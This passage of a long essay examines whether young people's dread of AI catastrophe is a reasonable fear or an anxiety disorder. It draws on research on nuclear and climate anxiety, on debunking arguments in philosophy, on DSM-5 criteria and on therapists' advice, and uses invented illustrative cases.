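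Other studies find a stronger link. In *Eco-Anxiety and Mental Health*, eco-anxiety had a correlation of 0.57 with general psychological distress, so the two shared about a third of their variation. The link was strongest for the eco-anxiety questions about emotional symptoms and weaker for those about being unable to stop thinking about the environment, so part of it may come from overlapping questions.

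A larger review, of 94 studies with 170,000 adults, examined whether climate anxiety was the same as general anxiety. Young adults, women and people on the political left were more anxious about the climate, even after the researchers controlled for general anxiety. The review's lead author, Clara Kühner, told Dunne (2025), in *What is 'climate anxiety'?*, that the two kinds of anxiety were therefore distinct, and that the result didn't mean that generally anxious people were also more anxious about the climate.

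The first half of that is right, but Rana and colleagues' correlation contradicts the second, because anxious young adults do tend to be more anxious about the climate. Two things can be distinct and still correlated, as height and weight are. A correlation of 0.34 leaves plenty of room for causes besides temperament, and people's beliefs seem to be one. According to idw's *Study* (2025), a press release on the same review, people were more anxious if they believed that climate change was a real threat and that scientists agreed about it. This is what we would expect if the fear is a considered belief, although someone who is already anxious may also be readier to believe in a threat.

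People with more climate anxiety have lower wellbeing on average, but they are also more likely to save energy, join campaigns and support climate policies. Hedrih (2023), in *Heightened climate change concerns in adolescents linked to lower life satisfaction*, reports the same combination among adolescents, and those who worried more were also more pessimistic about the climate. The adolescents who tended to act were those who both worried and looked for ways to solve the problem. Diamond and Bachman would have counted some of these young people as concerned, some as despairing, and probably a few as both.

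### Frequent worry and accurate knowledge

Two studies of climate fear seem to conflict. In 2013, Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy found that people who habitually worried about the environment were no more prone, and if anything slightly less prone, to pathological worry, which is excessive, uncontrollable and spread across many subjects. They tended to be imaginative, open to new ideas and environmentally active. This makes their worry look like a reasonable response to a real problem.

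Hannes Zacher and Cort Rudolph found in 2023 that people who knew more about the environment had less climate anxiety. They tested the knowledge of 2,066 people in Germany instead of just asking how well informed they felt. The link was weak, but it remained after they accounted for personality and environmental attitudes. This suggests that climate anxiety comes partly from not knowing enough.

Both findings can be true because the researchers measured different things. Verplanken and Roy asked how often and how automatically people worried about the environment. Zacher and Rudolph used a questionnaire that includes more severe reactions, such as nightmares, crying and trouble concentrating. A biology student who thinks about climate change every day because she studies it would score high on habitual worry, even if she sleeps well. A classmate who knows little about it but lies awake after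 watching a video of a wildfire would score high on climate anxiety.

Knowledge can also strengthen one belief and weaken another. A student who learns climate science will become more confident that people are heating the planet and that the damage will get worse, but she will also learn that scientists do not expect humanity to die out this century. She should then worry more if she had thought the problem was exaggerated, and less if she had thought everyone was doomed. Across many people, knowledge and anxiety could therefore be only weakly correlated, even if each person responded sensibly to what they learned.

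Zacher and Rudolph's result may have other explanations. Anxiety may keep people's knowledge low if those who find the subject unbearable avoid reading about it. People can also see a lot of information, such as clips of floods, without learning how likely any particular outcome is. Ogunbode, Doran and colleagues, in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, studied 12,246 people in 32 countries and found more climate anxiety among those who saw information about the effects of climate change more often.

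### What carries over to AI

The three dangers differ in ways that affect how a young person could form a considered belief about them.

| | Nuclear war | Climate change | AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has anyone seen the harm? | Yes, at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but never in a large nuclear war | Yes, and it is getting worse | People have seen AI do damage, but nothing close to extinction |
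| Is the mechanism known? | Yes for the weapons; less so for the effects on the climate | Yes | No; experts disagree about how it would happen and whether it could |
| Do experts agree on how likely it is? | No | Yes on further warming; they do not forecast extinction | No; estimates run from almost zero to almost certain |

Fear of climate change has the firmest basis of the three, as long as it is fear of what scientists predict. Rana and colleagues quote the UN's climate panel as finding that human activities have "unequivocally caused global warming". They then describe the climate and ecological crises as potentially leading to human extinction, which does not follow from that finding. A student who moves from the first claim to the second goes beyond the scientific consensus, even though she may feel that science supports her.

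Nuclear war, like an AI catastrophe, was hard to predict and imagine. People knew what a bomb could do to a city, but nobody could calculate the chance of a war, and experts disagreed about how much of humanity would survive one. Beardslee wrote that thinking about nuclear war took "an act of the imagination" because it was so far outside young people's experience. Teenagers could at least start from pictures of Hiroshima, as Austin did. A student imagining an AI catastrophe has only arguments and some fiction to start from, so two students with the same fear may be picturing completely different events.

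The earlier findings about temperament probably apply to AI dread too. General anxiety was linked to both fear of war and climate anxiety, but it was far from equivalent to either. Nuclear and climate fear have different objects and arose decades apart, so it would be odd if AI dread were unrelated to temperament or entirely explained by it. The correlation between AI dread and general anxiety could well be higher than the 0.34 for AI anxiety, because a questionnaire about dread would overlap more with the GAD-7.

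The finding about knowledge is much less likely to carry over to AI. People who learn more about the climate are learning an agreed body of science, so their beliefs should become more alike. Because AI experts disagree, one student could reasonably finish a course on AI risk more frightened and an equally careful classmate less frightened. Finding no link between knowledge and AI dread therefore wouldn't show that the dread had nothing to do with reasons.

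AI may also be harder to put out of mind. In the early 1980s, seniors could cope by deciding that nuclear war wasn't about to happen. But some of the best-known warnings about AI, such as Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent risk within a decade, give dates when today's teenagers will still be in their twenties. Someone who accepts such a warning can't believe the danger is far off, though she could reject the date and accept the rest of the argument, as many experts do.

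The absence of a nuclear war since 1982 hardly counts against teenagers who thought the danger was serious, though people sometimes cite it to argue that fear of AI will look just as foolish in forty years. Suppose high school seniors in 1982 had 60 years left to live and a 50 percent chance of annihilation in that time, spread evenly. Their chance of reaching 2026 would have been about 60 percent (0.5 to the power of 44/60). Even with a 90 percent lifetime risk, it would have been 18 percent. Their survival is good evidence against only the most extreme predictions.

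## When a fear is reasonable and when it is a disorder

A teenager in 1982 could have been anxious by temperament and still right that nuclear war was a serious danger. Anyone who dismisses AI dread as a symptom of anxiety has to deal with this possibility. A careful version of the dismissal doesn't claim that AI is safe, only that frightened young people have no good grounds for their fear:

1. General anxiety causes young people's dread of AI.
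2. General anxiety doesn't track the risk from AI. It would be just as strong if AI were harmless.
3. If something that doesn't track the truth causes a belief, the belief is unjustified.
4. So the dread is unjustified.

Philosophers call this a *debunking argument*. Korman (2019), in *Debunking arguments*, finds such arguments in debates about morality, religion, colour, time and much else. They all use claims about what does or doesn't explain a person's state of mind to judge whether it is justified. In an example from Thurow (2018), *Debunking and fully apt belief*, Joe tells Jane that she thinks some police officers are innocent of murder only because she is afraid of black people. He challenges only how she reached her belief, and offers no evidence about what the officers did.

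### Testing the premises

The debunking argument's first premise, that general anxiety causes the fear, is at best partly true. General anxiety explains only a modest share of people's unease about AI, and nobody has measured how much of their dread it explains. Anxiety can also cause the fear in two different ways. A nervous student may feel sick and conclude that something terrible must be coming, or her nerves may lead her to read about AI for six months, after which the arguments convince her. The debunking argument works only in the first case.

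The second premise is more plausible. Leila was a worrier in primary school, before anyone had a chatbot, so her temperament can't be a response to AI. But an anxious person's fear may still be weak evidence of danger. Suppose that one alarming story in ten is about a real danger, and that an anxious student is frightened by 90 percent of the stories about real dangers and 60 percent of the others. When a story frightens her, the chance that the danger is real is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.54), or 14 percent, slightly more than the initial 10 percent. If a calmer friend is frightened by half of the stories about real dangers and only 5 percent of the others, the friend's fear raises the chance to 53 percent.

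The graduate who wrote *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* had worked herself up over so many worst-case scenarios that she compared herself to the boy who cried wolf. She couldn't talk to her family or friends about AI because they thought it was ridiculous. Because she had been frightened so often, they were right to treat her fear as little evidence of danger, but they could still have looked at what had caused it.

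Some people's anxiety does track danger well. *The Anxious Mind* (Kurth, 2018) describes Henry Marsh, a neurosurgeon who has performed more than 400 brain operations. When Marsh has to decide whether to cut away more of a tumour and risk damaging healthy tissue, he stops when he starts to feel more anxious. He credits this to experience, and he has seen how hundreds of operations turned out. Nobody has seen how a superintelligence turned out, so even AI researchers haven't been able to learn from outcomes in this way, and anxiety is mostly a poor guide to the risk of extinction.

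The third premise is false as it stands. One way to define tracking precisely is as *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person, using the same method, would not hold it if it were false. Thurow adapts an example from the philosopher Jonathan Vogel to show the problem with this test. A drunk man who is a poor shot throws a dart backwards over his shoulder without looking. He believes, with good reason, that he will miss the bullseye. He would believe this even if he were about to hit it, so his belief is justified but not sensitive.

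A calm student's belief that AI won't kill everyone would also fail the sensitivity test. If a catastrophe were coming without warning, she would keep believing she was safe until the day it happened.

Thurow builds a better premise from the work of another philosopher, Ernest Sosa, who holds that a competent belief comes from a skill used in a fit state and suitable conditions. If you have good reason to think that you didn't reach a belief competently, you aren't justified in keeping it. This premise counts against a student who believes in AI doom only because she feels sick, but not against the drunk man, who knows how such throws usually end. However, Thurow was writing about religion, and concludes that psychological theories of where religious belief comes from don't debunk most believers' beliefs, because most believers also rely on arguments. The same goes for a student who can give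 reasons for her estimate or has informed trust in an expert.

The argument can also apply to the people who use it. If gloom makes someone a poor judge of AI risk, so does cheerfulness, which lowered people's estimates of danger in Johnson and Tversky's experiment. A contented person who puts the risk at zero may have judged it no better than a gloomy one. Kahane (2011) raises a similar problem in ethics in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, arguing that people who use evolution to debunk particular moral views face a parallel argument against a much wider range of moral views.

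### The genetic fallacy

Rejecting a belief just because of where it came from is called the *genetic fallacy*. Jong and Visala, in *Evolutionary debunking arguments against theism, reconsidered*, say it confuses how people arrive at a belief with what justifies it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while daydreaming about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams aren't a reliable guide to chemistry, but the structure is right, and chemists have plenty of independent evidence for it.

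A belief's origin matters if nothing else supports it. Suppose a neighbour tells you that the bridge into town is about to collapse, and you later learn that he dreamed it. The bridge may still be about to collapse, but you have lost your only reason for thinking so and should go back to whatever you thought before he spoke. If he had also shown you an engineer's report, the dream wouldn't matter.

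A student who discovers that her 10 percent estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe came only from anxiety should give it up. She shouldn't replace it with zero, because her discovery is not evidence about AI. She needs a better source. If she used the median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, which was 5 percent, her estimate would fall by half.

### Whether a fear fits and whether it helps

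The debunking argument also wrongly shifts from belief to fear between its third and fourth lines. Even if every reason Leila gave for her belief were bad, her fear could still be fitting, because whether a fear is fitting depends only on the danger.

The idea of a fitting fear comes from the philosophy of emotion. In 2000, as Yao recounts, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned moral philosophers not to confuse whether an emotion is *fitting*, meaning that it represents its object accurately, with whether it is morally right to feel it. *Rational Sentimentalism*, a review of their later book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, uses the example of a racist joke. The joke may be funny, in which case amusement fits, even though there are moral reasons not to be amused. D'Arms and Jacobson used the term *moralistic fallacy* for the mistake of inferring that a joke isn't funny because it is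 wrong to laugh.

By the same reasoning, whatever is fearsome merits fear, but something can cause fear without meriting it. Naar (2021) mentions a man who is frightened by a dog that isn't fearsome, because it poses no threat to him.

People make a similar mistake about AI when they judge whether a fear is accurate by how it affects someone. If dread is ruining a person's life, that is a good reason to want relief, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone sometimes make the opposite mistake and forget that a 15-year-old's lost sleep does nothing to prevent it.

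Fear of a danger can be reasonable even if the danger never comes about. Someone who plays Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers will probably live, but is still right to be afraid. Similarly, a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe would merit some fear even if humanity came through unharmed.

Kurth thinks that anxiety is particularly suited to dangers like AI catastrophe, where nobody knows whether the harm will come. He describes it as a response to "problematic uncertainty" that makes people more careful and leads them to seek information. On that view, some anxiety about AI is fitting as long as nobody can rule out a catastrophe, and the dispute is about how much. Kurth separates this emotion from an anxious *mood*, which reflects a person's own state, such as exhaustion, and isn't about anything in particular. A student in such a mood at the end of exam week may find AI more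 threatening than usual, but also unrelated things, such as her landlord or a cough.

Anxiety can also do good. Kurth tells the story of John Woolman, an eighteenth-century abolitionist whose employer told him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman felt uneasy but wrote it. His unease grew as he wrote, and he told his employer and the buyer that he thought keeping slaves was inconsistent with Christianity. Without that unease, he might have handed over the bill and said nothing. Kurth accepts that anxiety can paralyse people, and quotes a review of research on tests and similar settings that found anxiety mostly harms performance.

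Unlike Woolman, the graduate who wrote *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* had no decision in front of her. She spent a month looking for a moderate expert consensus, didn't find one, and ended up spending every free second checking the estimates of anyone who sounded credible. Kurth values this kind of information-gathering, but hers had no natural end because the experts don't agree. She also found it hard to save money or look for a job she liked. Her fear may well have fitted the danger, but by then it wasn't helping her.

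### An anxious person who is right and a calm one who feels nothing

Suppose that the true chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 is 20 percent. Nadia and Tom, two invented nineteen-year-olds, both give that figure.

Suppose Nadia and Tom both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20 percent. Nadia says this because she gives roughly the same figure for everything, including the chance that her next flight will crash. She has read a few headlines about AI and feels dread most days. Tom has spent a year working through the arguments on both sides, and he believes his estimate but feels nothing about it.

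Nadia's estimate of 20 percent is right only by luck, since she would have said the same if the true chance had been one in a million. The debunking argument succeeds against her belief, and she ought to give it up until she finds a better basis for it. But anyone who told her there was nothing to be afraid of would be wrong, because a good deal of fear is in proportion to a one in five chance of death.

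There is nothing wrong with Tom's belief, but it is harder to say whether he has gone wrong in some other way. A danger can merit fear without everyone having to feel it, just as every death in the news merits grief though nobody could grieve for them all. Kurth is more critical of calm. He imagines that your mother has Alzheimer's disease and has always been terrified of nursing homes, and a doctor advises you to move her into care. If you felt no unease about that choice, you would seem disturbingly detached. This criticism applies to people who face a hard choice, and Tom, who is studying history, may not face one. It would apply to him if he took a job training more powerful AI systems while still believing the 20 percent figure, and never felt any doubt about it.

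We could also ask how Tom reacts to other dangers of the same size. He would presumably be frightened if his sister had a one in five chance of dying in an operation this week, yet he is calm about an AI catastrophe that might also kill her. Perhaps he has never pictured the catastrophe, or perhaps he has simply had a year to get used to the idea. He needs to care whether people die, which he could show by how he votes or which jobs he turns down, but he doesn't need to feel dread.

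So Nadia has made the clearer mistake and might also need a doctor, even though she is the one whose feelings fit the danger.

### The criteria for a diagnosis

DSM-5, the diagnostic manual of the American Psychiatric Association, sets these conditions for generalized anxiety disorder:

- The person has excessive anxiety and worry about several events or activities, on more days than not, for at least six months.
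- The person finds it difficult to control the worry.
- The worry comes with at least three of six symptoms, or one in a child: restlessness, tiring easily, poor concentration, irritability, muscle tension and disturbed sleep.
- It causes significant distress or impairs the person's work, schooling or social life.
- No drug, medical condition or other mental disorder explains it better.

Under the manual's definition, worry is excessive when it is out of proportion to how likely the feared event is or how bad it would be. Clinicians can make a fair guess at both for most worries. A student with excellent marks who spends every evening worrying that she will fail, for example, is worrying too much. To judge a fear of AI in the same way, a clinician would need to know the chance of a catastrophe, which experts put anywhere from almost zero (LeCun) to almost certain (Yudkowsky). An hour of worry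 a day is plainly excessive if LeCun is right, but it is hard to say how much worry would be excessive if Yudkowsky is.

So Hye Jo, a psychiatrist at Yeungnam University in South Korea, writes in *Artificial intelligence anxiety* that clinicians must determine whether a patient's fear is disproportionate to the actual threat. Jo doesn't estimate how large the threat of extinction is, and psychiatrists can't be expected to know. A clinician could use the patient's own estimate instead. If she worries far more about AI than about other dangers she considers just as likely and just as bad, her worry is excessive by her own standards. This test would miss a patient who worries about everything to the same degree.

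The other criteria don't depend on the size of the danger. A clinician can ask whether a student can put AI out of her mind for the length of a film, whether she is sleeping, and whether she still sees her friends. Clinicians should be able to agree on the answers whether they consider extinction certain or absurd.

People could disagree about whether a patient is impaired when she has changed her life because of what she believes. Blair left MIT partly because she thought she might not live to graduate, which may look like impairment to a sceptic and like good sense to someone who shares her estimate. A fairer test is whether the person can still do what she thinks is worth doing. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety*, by a psychotherapist who works with people in that field, describes the disguised case of Dmitry, an undergraduate who thinks about AI safety all the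 time, works harder than he ever has, and burns out. He then becomes depressed because he can no longer work on AI safety, so even someone who shared all his beliefs would have to call him impaired.

A student who worries only about AI doesn't meet the criteria for generalized anxiety disorder, even if she sleeps very badly, because the diagnosis requires worry about several things. Jo says AI anxiety isn't a separate diagnosis either, and treats it as a stress response that can worsen existing problems. Clinicians should work out whether a patient has a passing concern, trouble adjusting to change, existing anxiety or depression that has got worse, or something like obsessive rumination. They should also check *reality testing*, the ability to tell what is real from what isn't, because some patients have fixed, unrealistic ideas about AI watching or controlling them.

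### Four young people

Because fit and impairment are separate, all four combinations are possible. The people in the table below are invented, as is the 10 percent figure for the true chance of a catastrophe by 2050.

| | The fear impairs their life | The fear does not impair their life |
|---|---|---|
| **The fear fits** | Ines, 20, is moderately afraid of an AI catastrophe, but the thought comes every night at bedtime. After two months of short nights she is failing her courses. | Daniel, 22, is about as afraid as Ines. He goes to his classes, sleeps well and writes to politicians about safety testing. |
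| **The fear does not fit** | Kai, 15, misread a headline and thinks AI will certainly kill everyone by Christmas. He has stopped going to school. | Beth, 18, believes her maths app secretly controls missiles. She shudders when she opens it, then does her homework. |

Ines's fear can be fitting even though it wrecks her studies, because even a moderate fear can do a lot of damage if it always comes at the time of day when she needs to study. Similarly, a parent who can't concentrate at work while a child is in intensive care isn't mistaken about the danger.

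Ines and Kai need different kinds of help. Reading the article with Kai could help him a great deal. Ines already knows what it says, and would rightly distrust a therapist who told her that AI was harmless. Daniel needs no treatment. Beth needs to find out what her app does, and if she can't be talked out of her belief, someone should check her reality testing.

If the true chance of catastrophe turned out to be one in a million, Ines and Daniel would both move to the bottom row. Ines would still be sleeping four hours a night, so a clinician can decide to treat her without first settling the argument about AI.

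### What clinicians report

In October 2026, the therapist Candice Thompson said that talking about fears of AI had become a regular part of her working day. Thompson practises in Silicon Valley, but according to Coleman she hears the same fears from clients who don't work in technology. Another therapist, Mark Wilkes, calls the feeling "techistential dread", meaning the disorientation of not knowing whether a new advance will help people or threaten them. His term covers more than a fear of extinction, and neither therapist gives figures.

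KIRO 7's *Survey* (2026) reports that one in four Americans feel anxious about AI. Thriveworks, a therapy company with an interest in people seeking therapy, supplied both the article and the figure. The figure covers reactions to AI in general, including irritation with customer-service chatbots.

BACP's *The impact of AI on people at work* describes practitioners who support anxious clients while watching how AI may affect their own jobs. A therapist who also privately feared extinction might see a patient's despair as a reasonable response to the news and miss the patient's depression, much as a doctor might miss depression in a cancer patient who has an obvious reason to be sad.

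The opposite mistake seems to happen too. *6 non obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes another disguised case, Bella, an anxious person who learns that nobody knows for sure how to make advanced AI do what people intend. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious because she feels that even her therapist doesn't understand her. We can't tell from one altered case how common this is, but a therapist's reassurance about AI is unlikely to help someone who thinks she knows more about AI than the therapist does.

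### Which advice assumes that the fear is mistaken

Research on how to treat fear of AI is limited, according to Jo, who mostly adapts methods that therapists use for other kinds of anxiety. Some of these methods depend on AI being less dangerous than the patient thinks.

Jo recommends helping patients see AI as a tool they can understand and manage instead of an uncontrollable threat. That is sensible for someone nervous about new software at work. But experts disagree about whether AI will remain a manageable tool, so a therapist who said this to a student afraid of extinction would be taking a side.

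Exposure has a similar problem. Jo suggests that patients gradually use AI for easy tasks, such as summarising documents, and notice that it is less dangerous than they expected. In Futurism's *AI Anxiety*, the psychologist Elaine Ryan also advises people not to avoid AI, so that familiarity can reduce their fear. An hour with a gentle dog gives someone who is afraid of dogs evidence about dogs, but fifty harmless summaries are almost no evidence of what a far more capable system would do. The summaries might also impress a frightened student with how capable AI already is.

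Cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches patients to check their frightening thoughts against the evidence, may or may not help with a fear of AI catastrophe. Jo lists overestimating probabilities and all-or-nothing thinking among the errors it corrects. A therapist could help Kai by showing him that hardly any expert expects everyone to be dead by Christmas, and wouldn't have to believe that AI is safe to do so. Leila, whose estimate is 10 percent, is making no obvious error that a therapist could correct. The example thoughts in Jo's article are about jobs and personal failure. A patient who thinks that AI will take over her whole job can learn to think that it will take over some tasks, while her judgment still counts. A similar change would do little for a patient who thinks that AI will kill everyone, because the thought that it may kill some people is still frightening.

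Other advice works whether or not the fear is reasonable. In acceptance and commitment therapy, a patient learns to say "I am having the thought that AI will kill us" instead of "AI will kill us". This puts some distance between her and the thought without settling whether it is true. The therapist then asks what she wants to do with her day even if she stays anxious. Meaning-centred therapy, which Jo also recommends, began as a treatment for people with advanced cancer, so it can't depend on the danger being imaginary.

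The practical advice is also mostly neutral. Jo suggests choosing a few reliable sources, limiting the time spent on them, not searching for AI news before bed, and seeing people face to face. None of this requires Ines to change her estimate. A student who checks the news once a week will learn about as much as one who checks every hour.

Blashki, a doctor in Melbourne, goes further and tells patients to name what they fear, ask who is responsible when an AI system goes wrong, and support regulation, because he finds that worries usually ease once they become specific and people can act on them. He tells patients that AI anxiety "is not irrational", though he mainly has worries such as jobs and privacy in mind, and he thinks the more immediate risks are practical, such as poor security. It is harder to find a specific and useful action for a fifteen-year-old who fears extinction.

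### The complaint that therapy makes a public danger private

Critics complain that therapy for fear of AI treats a danger to everyone as an illness in the people who noticed it. If thousands of students who are afraid of what a few companies are building each learn in therapy to feel calmer, the companies carry on as before and fewer people object.

The same question arises with climate anxiety. According to Scientific American's *Therapists Are Reckoning with Eco-anxiety*, there is no standard definition of when that anxiety becomes unhealthy, and without clear guidelines many therapists treat it as an unhealthy response. The psychologist Susan Clayton told the magazine that anxiety is unpleasant but not necessarily bad, because it signals something that needs attention. John Woolman, for example, objected to slavery while writing a bill of sale for an enslaved woman because the task made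 him uneasy. If a doctor had cured that unease, he might not have objected.

A diagnosis can also make it easier for other people to dismiss what a student says about AI. Her parents, for example, can attribute it to the disorder. This is the debunking argument with a doctor's authority added. If Foulkes and Andrews are right about mental-health awareness, the label itself may also prolong some young people's distress.

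The main reply is that Ines needs to sleep this week and can't wait for a treaty. Helping her doesn't imply that the danger is unreal, just as doctors who treat asthma in polluted cities aren't defending the pollution. Futurism reports that Ryan tells her patients "this is still anxiety", which therapists know how to work with. Ryan can be right even if AI is as dangerous as her patients think.

Distress can also stop people from campaigning. One activist wrote in Scientific American that she started a campaign in college to shut down fracking in Los Angeles County, burned out within months, and found it difficult to function at a basic level. Treatment might have kept that campaign going. If concern and despair are as separate in AI dread as they were in nuclear fear, a therapist could relieve a student's despair without making her less concerned.

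The critics have a stronger case about what the treatments leave out. When AI threatens a patient's job, Jo wants employers to help with retraining and changes to the work, so that the patient's anxiety isn't treated merely as a personal weakness. Patients who fear extinction get no such recommendation, only things they must do for themselves. A therapist can't regulate AI companies, but she can tell a student that going to a public meeting is as reasonable a response to the fear as a breathing exercise.

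Nobody seems to have studied whether young people treated for fear of AI become less politically active. If they do, the critics have a strong case, at least if the danger is real. The critics don't have a strong case if Ines starts sleeping again and joins Daniel in writing to politicians.
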